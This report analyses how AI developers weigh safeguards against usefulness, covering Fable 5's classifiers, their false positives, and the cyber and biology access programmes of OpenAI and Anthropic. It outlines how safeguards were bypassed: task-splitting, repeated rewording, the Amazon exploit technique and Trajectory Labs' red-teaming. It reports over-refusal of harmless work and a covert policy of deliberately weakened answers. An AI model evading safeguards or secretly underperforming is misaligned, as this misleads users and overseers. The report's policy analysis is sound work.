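H includes only the harm that a restriction prevents, so it falls as uplift falls. Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary answer does good, but a refused attacker has a 90% chance of finding equally good help elsewhere. H is then 1,000 times B, so the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the developer should allow some requests it would otherwise have blocked.

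Anthropic applies this reasoning in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It aims to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't find. When many models can already find a flaw, Anthropic sees a benefit in letting Fable 5 find and fix it too, although the safety margin still blocks many such requests.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon catch up with the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

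A restriction on a new hacking ability may therefore delay attackers by only about half a year. That delay can still be very useful. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. But this argument supports a block only if defenders can use the model in the meantime, which is a reason to prefer an access tier. Because the delay is short, developers should probably also review their defaults every few months.

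If two rival companies offer equally capable closed models, each can correctly conclude that its own restrictions prevent nothing, because attackers can use the other model. Both may then drop their restrictions, although they could have prevented the harm if both had kept them. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it less likely that companies will drop restrictions in response to each other, but they bind only OpenAI.

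### What the arithmetic leaves out

Developers have to guess H, and a small chance of catastrophe can dominate the guess. Suppose there is a 99% chance that H is 1,000 times B and a 1% chance that it is 10 million times B. The average is about 101,000 times B, nearly all of it from the unlikely case, which lowers the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.001%. Two developers who agree about every ordinary misuse could therefore choose very different defaults if they disagree about one scenario. Almost any restriction looks justified if the imagined disaster is large enough, so a developer should have evidence that its model would make that disaster more likely.

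Attackers also adapt to restrictions, whereas a patient's illness doesn't depend on where the doctor sets the threshold for treatment. The simplest version of the medical model treats probabilities and costs as independent. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes this from the case in which they affect each other, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. If an attacker keeps rewording a blocked request and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. A tier that is easy to enter will also attract more malicious applicants, so both M and r may rise after launch.

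An attacker can also split a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts. Wybitul gives the example of asking how to modify a virus to evade the immune system. A classifier would probably block this question, but might allow a series of ordinary ones, such as which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise. H is small for each question but large for the whole series. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can miss such attacks because it rates one request at a time.

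Anderljung and Hazell point out that detection often works best when its details are secret, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. But secrecy makes it harder for honest users to understand why the developer blocked them and what they can do about it.

The model also treats benefit and harm as separate, although in cybersecurity a benefit to one user can reduce harm to others. When a hospital uses AI to find and fix a flaw, it becomes safer from every attacker, including those who use other products. In the example with H at 1,000,000, the tier was worth −494,000. If each of the 6,000 benign users admitted by the tier also prevented 100 of harm to others, the tier would be worth 106,000 and would be better than a block.

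This protection takes time to arrive, and a fix can help attackers at first because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

The model also leaves out fairness. The tier in the example shuts out 4,000 benign users, and the total is the same whether they are chosen at random or all come from countries whose certificates the developer doesn't recognise. Wybitul acknowledges that requiring certificates could exclude legitimate researchers in countries where they are unavailable, and suggests working with regional authorities and approving some people by hand in the meantime. Each manual approval raises C, so a developer that looks only at the total has little reason to offer them.

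The model fits at-risk users least well. Few of them would apply to join a tier, and the assumption that a block is worth zero may not hold for them. If refusing would leave a person in crisis worse off than a careful answer would, H is negative, and no value of p justifies refusing.

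## What do broad restrictions cost ordinary users?

A strict default also blocks harmless requests, and the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 provides some figures on the effect. Anthropic described the trade-off openly, and outside testers measured parts of it.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations and released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists what these classifiers look for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time.

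### Four categories of security work

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories according to how much they could help an attacker.

| Category | Examples | What the Fable 5 classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
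| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but still block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking existing malware apart to study it | Allow; most blocks are mistakes |

The categories rank tasks rather than people, so even the strictest one affects some legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. It blocks these techniques anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders.

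The safety margin blocks much of the low-risk category and some benign work. Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Someone who fools the classifier slightly can only get answers from within the margin, which are probably harmless, and needs a much better trick to get dangerous ones. Because of the margin, programmers and security staff have some of their routine requests refused.

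The burden on ordinary users grew within weeks of the launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government responded with export controls, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

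The new classifier was a poor trade if judged only by uplift, because it withheld something attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The classifier may still have been worthwhile if it helped end the suspension, which had left users without the model entirely.

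### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it was blocking more because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing high-risk research and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type scientists use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

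In another exercise, six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than all the specialist teams. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can replace some of the rare expertise such work has required.

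Blocking only this kind of help requires a classifier that can distinguish a weapons researcher from a medical student. In June, Anthropic had no classifier precise enough, so it sent almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later argued that the alternative was to hold back the entire model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

The broad block was probably better for nearly everyone than a delay would have been. People in other fields got the model early, and biologists could still use Opus 4.8. About 200 organisations previously had access to a model of this class, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The estimate of weeks or months seems realistic, since Anthropic released its improved biology classifier 59 days after the launch.

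Anthropic could have opened an access tier for biologists the day it launched Fable 5. It promised one in the following weeks, but in August it said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research. So the people with the most to gain from the model's scientific abilities waited longest. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to launch quickly, since it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

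### How much did users lose?

Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, and Anthropic did not say how many were of each kind.

An average also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 4% of sessions are about biology and all of them trigger a fallback, while no others do. The average fallback rate is only 4%, but biologists have lost the model completely while other users are unaffected.

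In an informal test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
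| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The 36% block rate depends on which subjects the tester chose. In the four subjects related to biology, chemistry and medicine, the classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. They blocked none of the 60 questions in other subjects. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals.

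Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology, so the classifiers were mostly working as intended, although the tester calls this a misfire. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and the results cover the classifiers only at the time of the test. The lack of blocks in computer security shouldn't reassure security professionals, because the test used textbook questions. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all the cybersecurity questions in its own tests.

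Vals AI also measured how much refusals lower Fable 5's score when no other model answers in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18%, the second-best result of any model. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 ranked 94th.

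The gap of about 38 percentage points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the questions. The same change in scoring lowered the result on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who looked only at the overall score would hardly notice the restriction.

These results also show how much fallback helps. A student who asks about giraffes in Anthropic's app gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is easily good enough for school biology. But a company that builds Fable 5 into its own product uses an API, a connection between programs, where a flagged request fails unless the company has set up a fallback. Blocked questions also produced errors in the informal test, which ran through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The tester warned that one such error could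 stop a much longer automated job.

Falling back to a weaker model helps less when a task needs the stronger one. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long and complex tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The interrupted tasks may have been harder, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards therefore probably lowered its score by about five percentage points. That is a substantial loss, especially since most coding has nothing to do with hacking.

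Users also gave up some privacy. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all Fable 5 traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic again let eligible business customers use zero data retention while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud.

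### What Anthropic corrected

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

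Anthropic made a similar correction for cybersecurity in September with Fable 5.1. It said that the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. In the same announcement, it also said that Claude Code users would see around 60% fewer interventions per session. This is a different claim, because it also counts interventions that are justified.

Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still doesn't allow this for compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. Allowing source-code searches would have reduced the number of interventions even if the classifier had been no better at recognising danger.

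The change was reasonable, since companies need to find flaws in their own code. But a customer who reads "60% fewer false positives" may think the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes under the same rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the model still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 does. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

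Anthropic has not published how many harmful requests get through now compared with before. That is the most important figure, because a classifier can produce fewer false positives by being more accurate or merely by blocking less. Anthropic said it had verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate.

Even a small change in that rate could matter. The made-up classifier catches 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Cutting its false positives by 85% would let through about 8,490 more harmless requests. If it then caught only 940 harmful requests, the change would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer did less than about 849 times as much damage as a harmless answer did good. That condition is easy to meet for questions about cake recipes or school essays, but almost certainly not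 for help with a biological weapon.

There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on a set of harmful requests, and the classifiers scored at the top of the scale. Anthropic also tested the model against an automated attacker that could call it up to 400 times per attempt, and Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

Outside testers had little success either. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attack code, but never got it from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into pieces that looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results by themselves.

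Given these tests, a large increase in missed cyber requests is unlikely. The tests can't rule out a small increase, because when a classifier already gets top marks on a test, that test can't show whether another version is slightly better. They also don't measure how often real attackers succeed.

### The restriction that users couldn't see

Anthropic designed one of Fable 5's original restrictions so that users would not notice it. The company worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. When someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers.

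The first version of the system card disclosed in one paragraph that Anthropic could weaken some of the model's answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or lightly retraining it. According to the wording that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

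AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", according to Goldman. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

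Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. In a statement to developers, which Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said it had hidden the restriction because people can probe visible safeguards, so these take time to make robust. It said it could target invisible ones more narrowly and launch quickly with very few false positives.

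Visible safeguards have to be broader than ones that weaken answers without telling the user. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, whereas someone who gets a weak answer may never realise that there was a safeguard to get around. A developer that uses visible refusals therefore also has to block requests close to the ones it wants to stop. For this reason, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

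Even so, the visible version is probably better for users. A researcher who sees a notice can try another product, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days on it, or abandon a good idea because the answer made it look bad. Hidden weakening would also have harmed users outside the affected 0.03% of traffic, because anyone working on AI would have had to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Instead, Anthropic later added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5.

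### When the model itself refuses

Early research on *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, studied models that reacted to alarming words. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that look like dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a running Python program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original default instructions, fully refused 38% of the questions.

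Anthropic's current models rarely refuse harmless requests. The company tests them on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 policy areas, with the extra classifiers turned off. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these questions through the API and 0.59% in the Claude.ai app, so most of the over-blocking its users experienced seems to have come from the classifiers rather than the model itself. However, Anthropic wrote the test questions itself and meant them to be clearly harmless, while real requests are often more ambiguous.

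The same tests measure both sides of the trade-off, which is rare. In the Claude.ai app, Anthropic adds standing instructions to each conversation, including safety instructions. The table compares Fable 5.1 with and without them.

| Setting | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| API, no added instructions | 5.33% | 0% |
| Claude.ai, with added instructions | 0.47% | 0.34% |

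The instructions prevented about 49 harmful answers for every 1,000 harmful requests and caused about 3 unnecessary refusals for every 1,000 harmless ones. But if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, they would cause about 70 unnecessary refusals for every harmful answer prevented. That may still be worthwhile, depending on the harm. Many of the answers that Anthropic counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

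### Do blocked users leave?

Little evidence exists on what people do after a harmless request is blocked. No published study appears to track whether they reword it, change products or give up.

The closest thing to evidence that users leave because of restrictions is a comment from Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Perla said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, and the comment doesn't show how many users left.

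Some blocked users apply to the developer for access. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton describes asking Claude Code about new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Opus 4.7's cyber safeguards blocked the question. The error message listed three options: editing the request, switching to an older model or applying to a programme for verified security professionals. Helton applied and was approved a few days later. Someone with a single question is more likely to reword it or go elsewhere than to apply.

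Anthropic recommends rewording flagged messages. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, explains that a flagged message can trigger another model switch for as long as it stays in the conversation. Editing the message before trying again often helps. But a strict classifier probably makes attackers harder to spot, because it pushes honest users to reword blocked requests as attackers do.

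The help page describes two further burdens on users that counting fallbacks would not measure. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect many later answers. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including those flagged for biology. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says it charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives. A customer who pays by usage can therefore pay for a wrongly blocked question and then again for the weaker model's answer.

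Anthropic could probably learn more from its own records. The August update suddenly removed most biology fallbacks, while the cyber restrictions changed little until September. If biology users became more likely to return after the update and security users did not, that would be good evidence that the blocks had been driving people away. Anthropic does not appear to have published this comparison.

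## How do verified-access tiers work in cybersecurity and biology?

A security professional or biologist whose work keeps triggering safeguards can ask the developer for more permissive access. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for this in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and greatly expanded them during 2026. Two papers from 2025 proposed different ways of deciding who gets access.

### Two designs on paper

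Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes restricting some kinds of AI answers to users with verified credentials. The developer would sort the model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and decide which credentials each category requires, such as a post at a recognised institution. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, and users would see it only if they had the verified credentials for that category. A virologist could get detailed answers about viruses but not code for cyberattacks.

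The classifier is the hard part of this design. It is usually smaller than the model it checks, so it may miss the danger in an answer too complex for it to process. Wybitul suggests building small modules into the model itself and training each one to handle a single risky category. Activity in a module would show which category the answer belongs to. This part of the proposal is only theoretical.

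*Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that developers promote access to low-risk cyber capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Under the proposal, some defenders would still get access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that they can prepare before attackers obtain similar ones. Access would depend partly on a defender's role and on how well it can use the capability.

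Under Wybitul's design, a small hospital with outdated software gets access only after it applies and shows its credentials. Under the design that favours defenders, the developer has a reason to seek the hospital out, because an attack on it could kill people. A freelance expert with excellent credentials who protects nothing critical would qualify under Wybitul's design but might have to wait under the other. Wybitul's design seems fairer to individuals, but favouring defenders probably protects the public better when a capability is new and attackers will have it within months.

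The real programmes combine both ideas. OpenAI, for example, checks who applicants are but also considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general.

### OpenAI's route, from the pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work while it adjusted them. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI committed $10 million in usage credits, for which teams with a record of finding and fixing security flaws could apply.

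By May, there were three levels of access: the default GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.5 with trusted access, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for a small group that protects critical infrastructure. With trusted access, GPT‑5.5 wrote attack code for a published flaw, but it declined to run the code against a live system and offered a safer check. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built the attack and used it to break into a test server.

OpenAI said it had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT‑5.5 on every cybersecurity test. At that stage, people who passed the extra vetting got a model that differed more in which requests it allowed than in how capable it was.

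OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two tiers, Blue and Red. Suppose a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software wants to join Blue. The process has five steps:

1. The researcher must be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak is available and pay for an eligible plan.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device with a secret that nobody can copy from it.
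3. Only then can they start the identity check.
4. OpenAI reviews the application. It considers the person's identity, the intended use, the risk and the likely benefit to cybersecurity.
5. After approval, the researcher switches Daybreak on before making a request, because it is off by default.

The hardware key protects against account theft. A criminal who can't pass the identity check might trick an approved user into typing a password on a fake website, but the key won't work there. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager instead. It first announced that the account-security requirement would take effect on 1 June for individuals using its most permissive models. Existing individual members then had until 1 October to add a hardware key.

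Members can lose access without misusing anything. If they turn off Advanced Account Security or remove their last qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw its approval, and they have to repeat the identity check. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI has also removed some people from Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval. It did not say how many people lost access or whether the fault had let unqualified people in.

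Blue members get fewer refusals on several models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Sol. On the newest model, GPT‑6.2 Astra, they have the same safeguards as unverified users, so a researcher in this tier has to choose between OpenAI's strongest general model and a more permissive one.

Only organisations can apply for Red, which covers authorised break-in tests and controlled research on software flaws. An administrator must submit the application, and OpenAI warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Red members get fewer refusals on GPT‑6.2 Astra and can use the specialised model GPT‑5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT‑6 Cyber requires separate approval, and organisations can connect to it only from approved internet addresses.

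The organisation then decides which projects and employees can use the extra access. Some safeguards still apply to Red members, so a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous may lead to a refusal, an error or a switch to another model.

Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. An organisation that already has zero data retention and wants to use GPT‑6 Cyber must also set up an arrangement called Private Safety Processing, probably because OpenAI would otherwise have no records to monitor.

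Members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. They may not resell their access, share it with customers or build it into a product, though OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for customer-facing services.

### Anthropic's route, from Glasswing to three tiers

In 2025, Anthropic was already letting some users work without certain classifiers. It vetted them by hand, looking at whether each user's organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

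In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure important software. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that the project began with about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was not yet releasing such models to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, it relied on very broad safeguards.

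Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. In the July version of the rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic promised a decision within about two business days and acknowledged that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake.

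Anthropic combined the two programmes on 6 October. The new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The table uses the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as they stood on 2 December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code and tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
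| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The freelance researcher can apply for Defense Access with any paid Claude plan. They show a passport or other physical photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. They must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password, and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model, so a thief who copies the key can use the model too. From 15 December, Anthropic will require a sign-in method that resists phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

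A company that breaks into clients' systems to test them would apply for Red Team Access, which requires much more proof. It must confirm that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and limits outgoing network connections, among other measures. It also needs evidence of its work in its own name. A recent credit in the CVE list (a public catalogue of software flaws) or a recognised testing accreditation is enough.

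A smaller firm without such proof instead needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits.

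Some of this evidence is much harder to fake than the rest. A CVE credit takes skill and leaves a public record, although a talented criminal could earn one too. For security measures, Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's own statement. In-house and government teams also have to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic therefore knows more about who its members are than about whether an attack is authorised.

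Data retention partly fills this gap by letting Anthropic review what members do after it has approved them. Anthropic requires it by default, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep zero data retention for internal use. The rule also limits access on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Only organisations with an exemption can join there for now, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of automated warnings.

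Specialized Access is for teams that test systems whose failure could endanger many people. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to attack such systems and that Red Team Access would block necessary work, so running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Anthropic also considers where an organisation works and whom it serves. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that someone could force a member to hand over its access. In the same document, Anthropic promises to be more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

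Some uses stay off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

The last of these will mostly catch careless people, since a competent attacker won't state a plan to cause harm. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a penetration tester with top-tier access still gets no extra help with biology.

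Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation using Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, exceeds its limit on users in the upper two tiers, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it removes some people. Smaller companies on Team plans can't restrict Defense Access to selected staff, because approval covers everyone in the account. That makes joining easy, but Anthropic depends on the company to know its own employees.

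#### Work for clients

Security firms mostly work on other people's systems, but approval for a tier covers only work on the member's own systems. A firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and review the results before the client receives them. The client never gives the model instructions or sees its raw answers.

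In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products built on this access. By December, it was accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It still doesn't accept products that let customers write their own prompts. These limits are sensible because, without them, one approved firm could pass on the restricted capability to thousands of customers Anthropic hasn't checked. Anthropic can remove a member that serves clients without approval.

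### How the two programmes differ

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals can join | Blue | Defense Access |
| Fewer restrictions on the newest model | Red members only | All tiers, for the work each tier permits |
| Account security for individuals | Physical security key | Multi-factor authentication, with stricter rules from 15 December |
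| Testing a client's system | Allowed with explicit permission | Needs separate approval as a service |
| Products for customers | Separate partner programme | Some defensive products, with separate approval |
| Zero data retention | Not included, handled separately | Only with an existing exemption |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what they give a verified individual. Anthropic lets a freelance researcher use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, while OpenAI gives the same person fewer refusals only on earlier models. OpenAI's rule will frustrate independent researchers, who may find flaws that companies miss, but someone who passes an individual identity check dishonestly also gains less.

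Anthropic is stricter about client work. OpenAI lets a member's staff test another organisation's system if they have the owner's written permission. Anthropic wants to know about the service first and requires a company officer to take responsibility for it. This takes up honest firms' time, but it gives Anthropic a record of where the capability is used.

The programmes also differ technically. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around its models, so Mythos members use the same underlying model that the public uses in Fable. OpenAI does the same for its general models but also offers separately trained Cyber models. A separate model is easy to withhold completely, while adjustable safeguards let the developer tailor one model to several kinds of work.

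### What has restricted access achieved?

Anthropic's main evidence comes from Glasswing. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity.

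The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic says it is probably an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean about 645,000 flaws if the multiplier applies to the partners' total. That multiplier is too high if the most successful partners were also the most eager to report their results. But even the lower figure suggests that the restricted release helped defenders a great deal.

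Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Claims Journal doesn't report how many flaws have been fixed. If most are still open, the partners hold a list that criminals would want to steal, which is one reason Anthropic's security rules are strict. A useful follow-up would report how many flaws were fixed, how quickly, and how many of the fixes reached users.

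The Glasswing figure of 129,000 flaws measures the benefit to honest users but not how much misuse the restrictions prevented, so it covers only one side of the earlier calculation. That benefit is a strong reason not to withhold Mythos from everyone.

The flaws that partners found with Mythos are not evidence against open access, because the same partners could have found them if Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April, and other defenders could have found more. The advantage of restricting Mythos was keeping it from attackers while the partners worked. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to know what attackers would have done with Mythos and how easily they could have used another model instead.

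Figures on applications would also help, though a high approval rate could mean either that nearly all applicants are honest or that the checks are weak. The number of revocations would be more informative if the developer gave the reasons, since losing a security key is very different from attacking a hospital. Anthropic's programme rules give target times for decisions but no totals for approvals, refusals or withdrawals.

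Developers can also help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and suggests repairs. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. Both measures resemble the idea in *Asymmetry by Design* that developers should equip defenders. They could help an organisation without specialists who can direct an AI model through an attack.

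### The biology programmes

Biologists have fewer ways in. OpenAI's programmes are for institutions, and none of them has a route like Daybreak Blue for someone working alone.

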